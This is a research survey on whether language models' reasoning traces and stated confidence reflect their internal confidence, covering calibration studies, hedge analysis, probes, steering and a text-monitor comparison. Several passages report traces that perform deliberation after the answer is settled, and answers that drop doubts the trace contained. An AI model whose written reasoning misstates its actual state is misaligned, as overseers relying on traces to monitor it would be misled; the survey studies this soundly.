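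Six models forecast events, took positions on posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, each under three prompts. GPT-4o read their reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. With chain of thought, the score M was positive in 51 of 54 setups, averaging 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. M is calculated per step, so the drift can accumulate over a trace. A prompt to think critically made almost no difference. When two copies of a model debated a forecast from opposing sides, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

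Forecasting setups with scores further from zero also made worse predictions. With a score near zero, the Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and with a score of 0.04 it was worse than 0.25. This is a correlation across setups, so the same weakness could make a model both forecast badly and drift.

The main doubt is whether the opening of a model's reasoning reflects its starting belief. A model might lean strongly towards one side but open with a neutral survey of the question. GPT-4o's scores would then show belief moving in a predictable direction, although only its expression had changed. Random errors in scoring the opening would have the opposite effect, because if GPT-4o scores an opening too high by chance, belief will tend to appear to fall afterwards. The results also come mostly from models not specially trained to reason.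 DeepSeek R1, the one reasoning model in the group, had the lowest score on ChangeMyView under all three prompts, about 0.05.

### Traces that consider alternatives

The best evidence that written reasoning can improve a model's stated confidence comes from reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Both groups reasoned in words before answering, but the reasoning models wrote longer traces in which they considered other answers, checked their work and changed course. Every model then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

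In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three of calibration error, Brier score and AUROC. Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen 72.7%, but their calibration errors were 0.129 and 0.042. On NonambigQA, another knowledge test, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than the ordinary GLM-4, yet its calibration error was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643). Six of the 36 comparisons are in doubt because the published figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical on every test, though these are different models, so one set is probably a copying error.

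Yoon and colleagues also cut the traces off at regular intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. The reasoning models' calibration improved gradually as the trace went on. The ordinary models showed no steady trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before they had written anything. This agrees with the harm Welch and colleagues found from ordinary step-by-step prompting, though the two studies measured confidence differently.

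To find out which parts of a trace mattered, they edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen and asked the model to answer again from the edited text. GPT-4.1 removed either the hedges or every passage that did not directly support the final answer. Accuracy stayed within a point of the original in all the edited versions:

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
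| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace at all | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives did the most harm. With only a one-sided trace, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no trace, though still somewhat better at ranking its answers. Removing hedges made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking, apparently because the hedges had lowered its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), an analysis of 15,282 traces from 15 models, similarly reports that training models to think makes them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that these acknowledgements often fail to predict whether the answer is right.

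Ordinary models can benefit from this style of reasoning too. After Yoon and colleagues added three examples of it to the prompt, GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

Self-reported confidence may have worsened on OK-VQA because the reasoning traces left little room to examine a rival answer. They averaged only 41 to 49 tokens for the three prompted models with published lengths. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking averaged 295 tokens, and the calibration error of its self-reported confidence was 0.339, compared with 0.382 for the ordinary version with step-by-step prompting and 0.330 for the ordinary version answering directly. The longer traces avoided most of the increase in error but brought no improvement over a direct answer.

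Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested one reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, on 270 questions. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or adding "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped early. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On questions that only required recalling a fact, 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy stayed about the same (51% and 53%).

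This is an improvement in discrimination, meaning that the model's stated confidence became a better guide to which answers to doubt, but the model remained far too confident. Its stated confidence averaged about 95% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Since it was right 63% of the time, its overall average confidence was about 89%, or 26 points above its accuracy.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, gave models tasks with many valid solutions, such as listing every conflict-free course timetable. They compared the models' stated confidence with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model found. Models with short reasoning usually stopped after a few solutions but were still highly confident. On timetables, their calibration error exceeded 0.78 in all three model families. Long reasoning reduced this error by at least 0.18. The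 error fell below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini but stayed above 0.56 for the open models.

Recall rose as well, so some of the reduction came from better performance, but confidence also fell. When Guan and colleagues interrupted long traces at successive points, later interruptions gave higher recall and lower confidence. A weakness of the main comparison is that short and long reasoning mostly came from different models, such as gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini. Only Qwen3-8B produced both kinds with the same weights. Recall is also a severe standard if a model's stated confidence refers to whether the solutions it listed are valid.

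### Does more reasoning make matters worse?

Even if exploring alternatives improves calibration, longer traces may not help more. Yoon and colleagues extended finished traces by adding "Wait" to the end, and calibration did not reliably improve. Podolak and Verma had more success with the same method, but much of their gain came in the first few hundred tokens, when the model went from no reasoning to some. Accuracy typically rises with the length of reasoning at first and then declines, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

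*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions that models answered wrongly at every depth of reasoning. From the lowest setting to the highest, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because every answer was wrong, calibration error here equals average confidence, which good reasoning should have lowered. But the selection leaves out every question that deeper reasoning solved, so the result does not show that calibration worsened overall.

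*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", made up details that fitted the date, and then wrote that it was fairly sure of 2005. The date was wrong. Additional reasoning can make a guess look well supported even though it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

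Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as they raised its thinking budget. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, hid the confidence label the scientists had attached to each, and asked the model to guess it. The model tended to guess labels that were too high. The test measures how well a model judges the evidence for a scientific claim rather than how sure it is of its own answer.

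*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that calibration gets worse past some amount of reasoning, and supports it with a proposition and an experiment. The proposition assumes that a model forms a first hypothesis and then writes text that increasingly supports it. It also assumes that confidence grows with the share of supporting text, while correctness depends only on the first hypothesis. More reasoning must then raise confidence without raising accuracy. How well this result applies to real models depends on how often they commit early, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can abandon their first hypothesis partway through.

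For the experiment, they wrote 47 trick questions and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts set the reasoning budget, from answering directly to trying several approaches and checking the work, so the actual amount of reasoning was up to the model. The implied confidence in the table is the sum of accuracy and the reported gap:

| Budget | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Implied average confidence | Reported ECE |
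|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

The calibration errors (ECE) in the last column cannot be right. By the paper's definitions, the ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the averages but not in the ECE. Every reported ECE is well below that gap. If the gap is correct, overconfidence halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, the opposite of what the title suggests. Confidence was at least 95% throughout, and the change was mostly in accuracy. Only 42% of responses were usable, and the discarded ones included hedged replies, so the remaining sample probably leans towards confident ones. The experiment gives little support to the claim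 that long reasoning causes overconfidence.

Correlations between length and confidence are hard to interpret, because models write more on harder questions. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, avoided this problem by comparing 16 traces that a small version of DeepSeek R1 wrote for the same question, across 500 mathematics questions. One popular score is the model's lowest average token confidence over any 2,048-token window in the trace. On competition problems from MATH500, this score had an AUROC of 0.585 for telling right traces from wrong ones, while preferring the shorter trace had an AUROC of 0.715. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score's AUROC fell to 0.486, which is no better than chance.

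Token confidence drifts slowly over a trace, so a longer trace is more likely to reach a low point by chance. A low score may therefore mean only that the trace is long. The score also measures confidence in the words of the trace, which can dip when the model writes "Wait" and recover within about 50 tokens. An overseer would be wrong to treat it as the model's confidence in its answer.

### Computation and conditioning

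Writing out its reasoning gives a model more steps of computation, and it also puts text before the answer that makes some answers more probable than others. Useful computation justifies greater confidence, but the text can raise confidence whether or not it is right. The budget studies by Lacombe and colleagues and by Hiremath and Hiremath, and the comparisons between short and long reasoning by Guan and colleagues, vary only the amount of reasoning, so they change the computation and the text at the same time.

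*CALIBER* (2026) points out another problem with comparing a model's confidence before and after a trace. The first figure is its confidence that it will be able to solve the question, and the second is its confidence that a particular answer is right. A model's confidence could rightly rise from 50% to 95% on a question it turned out to be able to solve.

Masking the answer in the trace comes closest to isolating the effect of conditioning. Welch and colleagues kept the question and answer the same and changed only whether the answer appeared in the trace. On OK-VQA, its presence accounted for nearly all the lost ranking quality. Yoon and colleagues' edits isolate the effect less well, because they shortened the trace as well as removing the alternatives, and another model did the rewriting. But the answers were about as accurate after the edits as before, so the increase in overconfidence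 came from what the model could read in its trace, not from worse answers.

Podolak and Verma approached the problem from the other side by holding the number of tokens roughly constant. In one condition, the model wrote a single trace of about 200 tokens and stated its confidence. In the other, it gave ten short answers independently, with about the same total length, and the researchers measured how much these varied. The independent answers involve a similar amount of text, but none of them is conditioned on the others:

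| Questions | One trace: accuracy | One trace: AUROC | Ten short answers: accuracy | Ten short answers: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Facts | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Using the tokens for one connected trace gave much better answers in mathematics, but separate attempts gave a better signal of which answers to doubt. Conditioning may be part of the reason, but the comparison cannot settle this because it used stated confidence for the single trace and variation between answers for the separate attempts. The two sets of answers also differed greatly in accuracy, so the confidence measures were tested on different mistakes.

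Conditioning on a trace doesn't always make a model overconfident. Podolak and Verma gave R1's traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which estimated from the text alone how uncertain R1's answer would be. With the longest traces, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 of R1's own stated confidence. Those traces contained rival answers and reasons for and against them, so a model conditioning on them had grounds for doubt. The lack of such grounds in traces that mention only the chosen answer would explain both the overconfidence in Welch and colleagues' short traces and the better calibration in Yoon and colleagues' long ones.

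## Do the doubts written in a reasoning trace match the model's internal confidence?

Experiments have found mismatches in both directions between the doubts written in a reasoning trace and the model's internal confidence. The model's confidence may already be high while it writes about rival answers, which gives readers reason to doubt, or it may be low when the text sounds sure. The size of the mismatch depends on which internal measure the researchers use and on whether they assess a single phrase, a whole trace or many traces.

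### An invented trace with three hedges

Suppose someone asks a model when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra, and the model writes in its reasoning trace: "Parliament first met in Melbourne, in 1901. It moved to Canberra in 1927, I think. Wait, maybe that was 1913. No, 1913 is when the city got its name. So it's probably 1927." The model then correctly answers "1927".

To judge a hedge, a researcher can cut the trace just before it, make the model answer at once, and read the probability of each year:

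| Hedge | Faithful if | Exaggerated if | Empty if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1927, I think" | 1927 has a probability of about 0.75 | 1927 has 0.99 | "I think" follows dates at 0.99 as often as dates at 0.6 |
| "Wait, maybe that was 1913" | 1913 has a real share, such as 0.25 | 1913 has less than 0.01 | Such sentences are equally common whatever the runner-up's probability |
| "probably 1927" | 1927 has about 0.7 | 1927 has 0.99 | "Probably" introduces final answers at every level of confidence |

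An empty hedge is an extreme form of distortion because the model uses it as often when it is confident as when it is unsure, so a reader can't identify one from a single trace. The last hedge could also hide doubt, since "probably 1927" would sound too sure if the model still gave the two years equal probability.

The researcher has to measure the model's confidence before the hedge appears, because writing "maybe that was 1913" can itself make 1913 more probable. The measure must also concern the same claim as the hedge. If the trace had said "the city got its name in 1913, I think", the probability of 1927 would be the wrong measure.

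### Three measures of the same traces

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared models' words with their internal confidence throughout long traces. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. They then scored each step using Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score, which is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence.

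The study covers seven models and five datasets: competition mathematics (AIME), expert questions from many fields (HLE), graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and puzzles based on short stories (MuSR). The main results are for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the traces of the full DeepSeek R1.

Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways. Recurrent confidence is based on the probabilities of the tokens in a step, and uses the similarity between the hidden states of neighbouring steps to select which tokens count. It weights the new step by 0.4 and the running value from earlier steps by 0.6, so early doubt fades slowly. Token concentration is the average log-probability of the five most probable tokens at each position, with the sign reversed, divided by 8 and capped at 1. It is high when all but the top token are very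 improbable. For step agreement, the researchers restarted the model ten times from just before a step and measured the share of continuations that a small language model judged consistent with the original step.

To score a whole dataset, they modified the procedure in which Yona and colleagues average faithfulness over ten fixed levels of confidence. The average confidence of long traces falls in a narrow range, which leaves many of those levels empty. The new score, cMFG*, sorts the traces by confidence, divides them into groups of equal size, and weights each group by the width of the confidence range it covers:

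cMFG* = Σⱼ wⱼ · fⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here fⱼ is the average faithfulness in group j and wⱼ is the width of the group's confidence range. If one group covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.7 and has an average faithfulness of 0.9, and another covers 0.7 to 1.0 and has an average faithfulness of 0.7, the score is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.4 = 0.75.

Averaged over the five datasets with an ordinary prompt, decisiveness was 0.717 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.628 for QwQ-32B. The other averages were:

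| Internal measure | R1-8B confidence | R1-8B cMFG* | QwQ-32B confidence | QwQ-32B cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent confidence | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 |
| Token concentration | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Step agreement | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |

The smaller model looks more faithful on the first two measures, and QwQ-32B looks more faithful on the third. The measures can also differ on whether the traces overstate or understate a model's doubt. On the AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-8B's decisiveness averaged 0.834. Token concentration was higher, at 0.909, which suggests that the traces overstated the model's doubt. Recurrent confidence and step agreement were lower, at 0.763 and 0.734, which suggests that the same traces understated it.

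The confidence measures also disagree on individual traces. In one LegalBench trace, QwQ-32B wrote that it was uncertain, changed course and then answered correctly. The trace's decisiveness was 0.565, and the three confidence estimates were 0.726, 0.676 and 0.880. Faithfulness ranged from 0.615 for step agreement to 0.870 for token concentration. So anyone who calls a trace like this unfaithful must say which internal measure it fails to match and why that measure should count as the model's confidence.

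None of the three measures is a direct estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Token concentration depends on an arbitrary divisor of 8. If the top token has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, the measure gives only 0.46, so a step that sounded 96% sure would look badly unfaithful. Step agreement measures whether the model would take the same step again. In a MuSR puzzle, QwQ-32B reached a wrong answer in three steps with a step agreement of 1.0, while DeepSeek-R1-8B reached the right one after 147 steps with 0.535. Step agreement is also noisy because it is estimated from only ten continuations. If a step's true agreement is 0.7 and its wording conveys exactly 0.7, sampling noise alone lowers its expected faithfulness to about 0.89.

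Like the score it modifies, cMFG* can be high even when the wording carries no information about the model's confidence. Suppose a model's confidence varies between 0.6 and 1.0 from trace to trace but stays constant within each trace. If every step had a decisiveness of 0.8, cMFG* would be about 0.90, higher than any score in the table.

Rank correlations are a better test of whether a model hedges more when it is less confident. Across traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.631 with token concentration but only at 0.104 with step agreement. Across single steps, it correlated at 0.445 with token concentration, 0.163 with step agreement and 0.210 with recurrent confidence. The hedges therefore vary mainly with how predictable the surrounding words are. This may partly reflect writing style, because the text after "Wait" can continue in many ways even if the model is sure of its answer.

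Comparing models with and without reasoning training gives clearer signs that traces exaggerate doubt. Gani and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of it trained on long traces from DeepSeek R1. On SuperGPQA, the median response grew from about 800 to 7,300 tokens, and the wording became much more hesitant, with decisiveness falling from 0.804 to 0.463. Yet both measures of internal confidence rose slightly, recurrent confidence from 0.841 to 0.888 and token concentration from 0.739 to 0.787. For a Qwen model, decisiveness fell from 0.959 to 0.584 while recurrent confidence barely changed, though token concentration also fell, from 0.909 to 0.822.

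Some of the drop in decisiveness may come from how the judge scored the steps. Its instructions include an example of two questions that make no claim, rated 0.011. By that standard, "Should I check the second case?" is extremely indecisive, even though it expresses no doubt about any claim. Long traces contain many such remarks, so the judge may have counted some planning as hedging.

### Deliberation after the answer is settled

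In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined when a model's final answer becomes predictable, instead of rating words for decisiveness. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and from GPQA Diamond, which requires multi-step reasoning.

Three methods were used to predict, at each point in a trace, the answer the model would eventually give, whether right or wrong. The first was a probe that combines the hidden states from all positions so far and learns which positions to weight most. The second, forced answering, cut off the trace, made the model answer immediately and compared the probabilities of the four options. The third was a monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read only the text and could reply "N/A" if the trace did not yet favour an option.

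The probe that combines hidden states predicted R1's final MMLU answer 88% of the time, averaged over positions. A linear probe that used one position at a time was right only 32% of the time, close to the 28% for a control trained on random labels. Someone who tried only the linear probe could have concluded that the hidden states contained almost no information about the final answer.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by how fast each method's accuracy rises over the trace:

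performativity rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

For example, if the probe's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points over the whole trace and the monitor's by 50, the rate is about 0.4. They calculated the same rate for forced answering:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
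| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the text fell far behind the internal signals on easy questions but developed at nearly the same pace on the hard GPQA questions. The probe had been trained only on MMLU, but a weak probe alone doesn't explain the GPQA result, because forced answering gave almost the same figure. A rate near zero doesn't mean that the text reveals everything in the hidden states, because two accuracy curves can rise in parallel with a constant gap between them. On GPQA, the probe and forced answering did stay somewhat more accurate than the monitor.

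One of R1's traces, on a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", illustrates the large MMLU figure. The probe put over 90% on option B before the reasoning began, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence did not change. This is the main evidence that reasoning traces exaggerate doubt, because the text reads as if the question were still open when the answer is already almost certain.

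Boppana and colleagues ended R1's traces as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half as many tokens.

Much of the gap between probe and monitor, though, comes from traces that state no confidence, rather than from false claims of doubt. A trace may compare four options in neutral terms, for example, and the monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" in such cases. Checking an answer held at 90% confidence is also reasonable, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. In a question about Python, the probe's estimate for R1 rose to 90% on an option that was right only for an older version of the language. The difference between versions came up at step 38 of the trace, and the probe moved to another option. Until then,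 the deliberation would have looked needless.

A better test of exaggerated doubt is whether models express second thoughts when their internal confidence is high. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark three kinds of second thought: backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisation. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout. Second thoughts made up 2.0% of steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

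Written second thoughts are therefore more common in traces where internal confidence is lower or shifts. These rates do not support the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. Combined with R1's overall rate of 3.8%, the rates imply that about 15% of its second thoughts came in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. The doubt written in those traces was probably exaggerated, unless it was about a detail that didn't affect the choice of answer.

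The timing of reconsiderations is even less informative. In R1's MMLU traces, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence as in other stretches of the same length. This pattern did not hold on GPQA, varied between analyses for GPT-OSS, and changed with the length of the window. A reader who sees "Wait" can infer that the trace as a whole is somewhat more likely to be uncertain, but not that the model's belief has just changed.

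### What leads a model to backtrack

Reasoning models often check an answer repeatedly without changing it. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined over 9,000 traces from three open 32-billion-parameter models answering questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. They marked every sentence in which the model reached an answer and could have stopped. About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, but those traces gave it 4.7 to 8.6 times on average, depending on the model.

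After a model writes "Wait", its answer changes less often than one would expect if the answer had a serious chance of being wrong. This doesn't prove that the doubt was exaggerated, because a model may correctly doubt an answer and then fail to find the mistake. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested whether something like internal confidence controls the backtracking.

At each proposed answer, they asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 9, a kind of report whose reliability is a separate question. They took 100 cases with high confidence and 100 with low confidence, and subtracted the average hidden states:

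confidence direction = average state (high) − average state (low)

For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the difference between each trace's last proposal, after which the model stopped, and its earlier ones. They then added or subtracted each direction in the hidden states just after a proposed answer. The table gives the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting, first on the probability that the next word is a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But", and then on the stated confidence:

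| Model | Backtracking: confidence direction | Backtracking: commitment direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Stated confidence: commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The researchers derived the confidence direction without any examples of backtracking, yet it controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction did. The commitment direction had much less effect on stated confidence, perhaps because it seems to act mostly on the choice of connecting words. In Olmo, the logit lens links the negative end of the commitment direction to "But" and "However", and links the confidence direction to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other.

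Sustained steering also changed the length and wording of the reasoning that followed. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence direction after a mid-trace proposal, the rest of the trace was 1,323 tokens shorter on average and contained 4.2 fewer proposals, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting the direction made it 2,511 tokens longer, with 4.8 more proposals. In one mathematics trace, Olmo had proposed 107 and then written doubts about its initial assumption. With the direction added, it wrote that its attempts had consistently led to 107 and ended its reasoning.

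These results are evidence that backtracking words partly reflect the model's internal state, since changing an internal signal related to confidence changes how often they appear. They don't show how much of ordinary backtracking this signal causes. Across all models and datasets, stated confidence and the decision to stop correlated at only 0.15. How far hidden states pointed along the confidence direction correlated with stopping in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), but not in the distilled R1 model (0.00). Cheng and colleagues also saw traces in which the model stopped without confidence, settling for an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem.

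The wording of a trace also affects how long the model reasons. Adding a confident sentence after a proposed answer made all three models end their reasoning sooner, and had a stronger effect than adding the confidence direction at a single token. A written hedge can therefore prolong the reasoning, and a reader may take the longer reasoning as further evidence of doubt.

### Do hedges predict wrong answers?

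A hedge that doesn't match any internal measure could still be useful if it appears more often before mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that acknowledgements of uncertainty often failed this test. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, had more success by counting hedges together with phrases that announce a check:

ratio = hedges / (checking phrases + 1)

The Canberra trace contains three hedges ("I think", "maybe" and "probably") and no checking phrases such as "let me check", so its ratio is 3. With two checking phrases it would be 1. The assumption is that doubt matters less if the model goes on to check. Because models use different words, Pandey and colleagues built a separate list of phrases for each one from 90 traces, without using the correct answers.

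The study covered seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, with 5,455 responses. The ratio alone had an average AUROC of 0.751 for telling right answers from wrong ones, about the same as stated confidence (0.745) and better than trace length (0.696). A sampling method that compares the meanings of ten answers scored 0.741. Adding the ratio to stated confidence, after putting both on a common scale, raised the average to 0.790. This was a statistically significant gain over stated confidence alone, so the hedges contained some information that stated confidence did not. But the improvement over stated confidence plus trace length, which scored 0.775, was not significant.

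Traces with no hedges led to the right answer 96.1% of the time (1,330 of 1,384). Accuracy over all responses was about 80%, which means that traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. The absence of hedges is therefore a much stronger sign that an answer is right than their presence is that it is wrong. An overseer who rejected every hedged answer would reject about three right answers for each wrong one.

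Pooling the models makes the signal look somewhat stronger than it is, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast supplied 60% of the unhedged traces, while Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied only seven, four of which led to right answers. These three commercial models also show a summary of their reasoning instead of the full trace, so the wording partly reflects how the provider condensed it. Pandey and colleagues rechecked the 54 answers marked wrong and classified only eight as clear mistakes by the model. Counting only those eight as errors would raise accuracy to 99.4%, but the researchers did not recheck the answers marked right, so any errors among those remain uncounted.

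Hedges can predict mistakes without reflecting a model's internal confidence. If a model hedged whenever a question looked difficult, its hedges would predict errors even if they had no connection to its probabilities for the answers. A model could also express its confidence faithfully and still fail to signal its mistakes, like the imagined model that was confident in falsehoods. Pandey and colleagues compared hedges only with correctness, so their results don't show whether the hedges matched the model's internal confidence.

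### Doubt that disappears from the answer

A trace can also contain a warranted doubt that the final answer omits. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) reports this in models that interpret video. The researchers used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of questions and videos. In each pair, one version can be answered from the video and the other can't, because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question makes no sense. For instance, a model might be asked which bin a ball falls into when the video stops before it lands. The right response is that the outcome can't be determined.

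Most of the sixteen models usually answered the unanswerable items anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined most often, on 49% of them, and GPT-5 Mini declined on 3%. Pramono and colleagues took about 100 of these failures to decline from each of several models and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for doubt in the reasoning. In the three models with visible reasoning, 17% to 24% of the failures had doubt about the evidence in the trace but a definite final answer. Claude's labels for doubt agreed with those of two human annotators 89% of the time.

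Choosing one token at each step can't have caused this erasure, because the doubt was already in the text, as tokens the model could attend to when it wrote the answer. The model failed at the second step, describing the uncertainty to the reader.

The 17% to 24% is a share of failures, so it leaves out every trace in which doubt led the model to decline. Comparing related models gives some idea of how often that happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 4 to 13 percentage points more often with reasoning than without it, depending on the type of question. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL had the highest rate of doubt in its failed traces, at 24%, but generally declined less often than the version without reasoning. On nonsensical questions about chaotic scenes, the thinking version declined 71.7% of the time and the other version 82.3%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that training which rewards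 fluent, committed answers may explain this, but they did not test it.

When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL declined to answer 74% of unanswerable items, up from 29%. It also declined more often on answerable items, but still on only 5.5% of them. The models could therefore recognise many unanswerable items, but answered them anyway when given an ordinary prompt.

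Experiments on hidden states support this. Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable items in one group of questions and tested them on another. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 and stayed about the same when they limited the unanswerable items to those the model had answered anyway. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best layer for each test. They found similar results for two other open models, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-Video-7B.

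They also computed the average difference between hidden states for unanswerable and answerable items, and added it to the model's states while it responded to answerable questions. This raised the share of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B declined from 11% to 54% with the prompt that invited caution, but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt seems to prevent the added signal from reaching the answer in Qwen, but only partly in Gemma and not at all in LLaVA, where adding the difference raised the share to about 50% under both prompts.

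## What does a model's stated confidence report?

A model's stated confidence predicts whether the model will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, although most readers take it as the chance of being right. The model could derive the figure from the probabilities of its answer tokens, assess the answer when asked for its confidence, or retrieve an assessment it made earlier. Experiments on hidden states suggest that it mostly retrieves an earlier assessment.

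### Where the figure comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced stated confidence through Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A language model can't attend to later text, so if the label depends on a confidence signal at the line break, Gemma computed that signal before processing the request.

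The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for 25 correct answers labelled "No chance" from the average for 25 correct answers labelled "Almost certain". Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The same intervention one token later had no effect. At the line break, the effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma wrote the label, it was strongest in layers 30 to 35. These later layers suggest that the signal travels from the line break to the end of the prompt.

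To test whether the hidden state at the line break held information about confidence and not just the answer's content, Kumaran and colleagues replaced it with the state from a different question. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar confidence.

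The researchers also blocked attention between chosen positions. When the last token could no longer attend to the question or the answer, the label changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. In a shorter prompt, blocking attention to the line break changed the figure in about 21% of cases. Gemma therefore doesn't seem to reassess the answer when it reaches the request. But after the researchers removed the information in the answer, restoring the original state at the line break recovered only 24% of the lost confidence, so the line break is not the only source.

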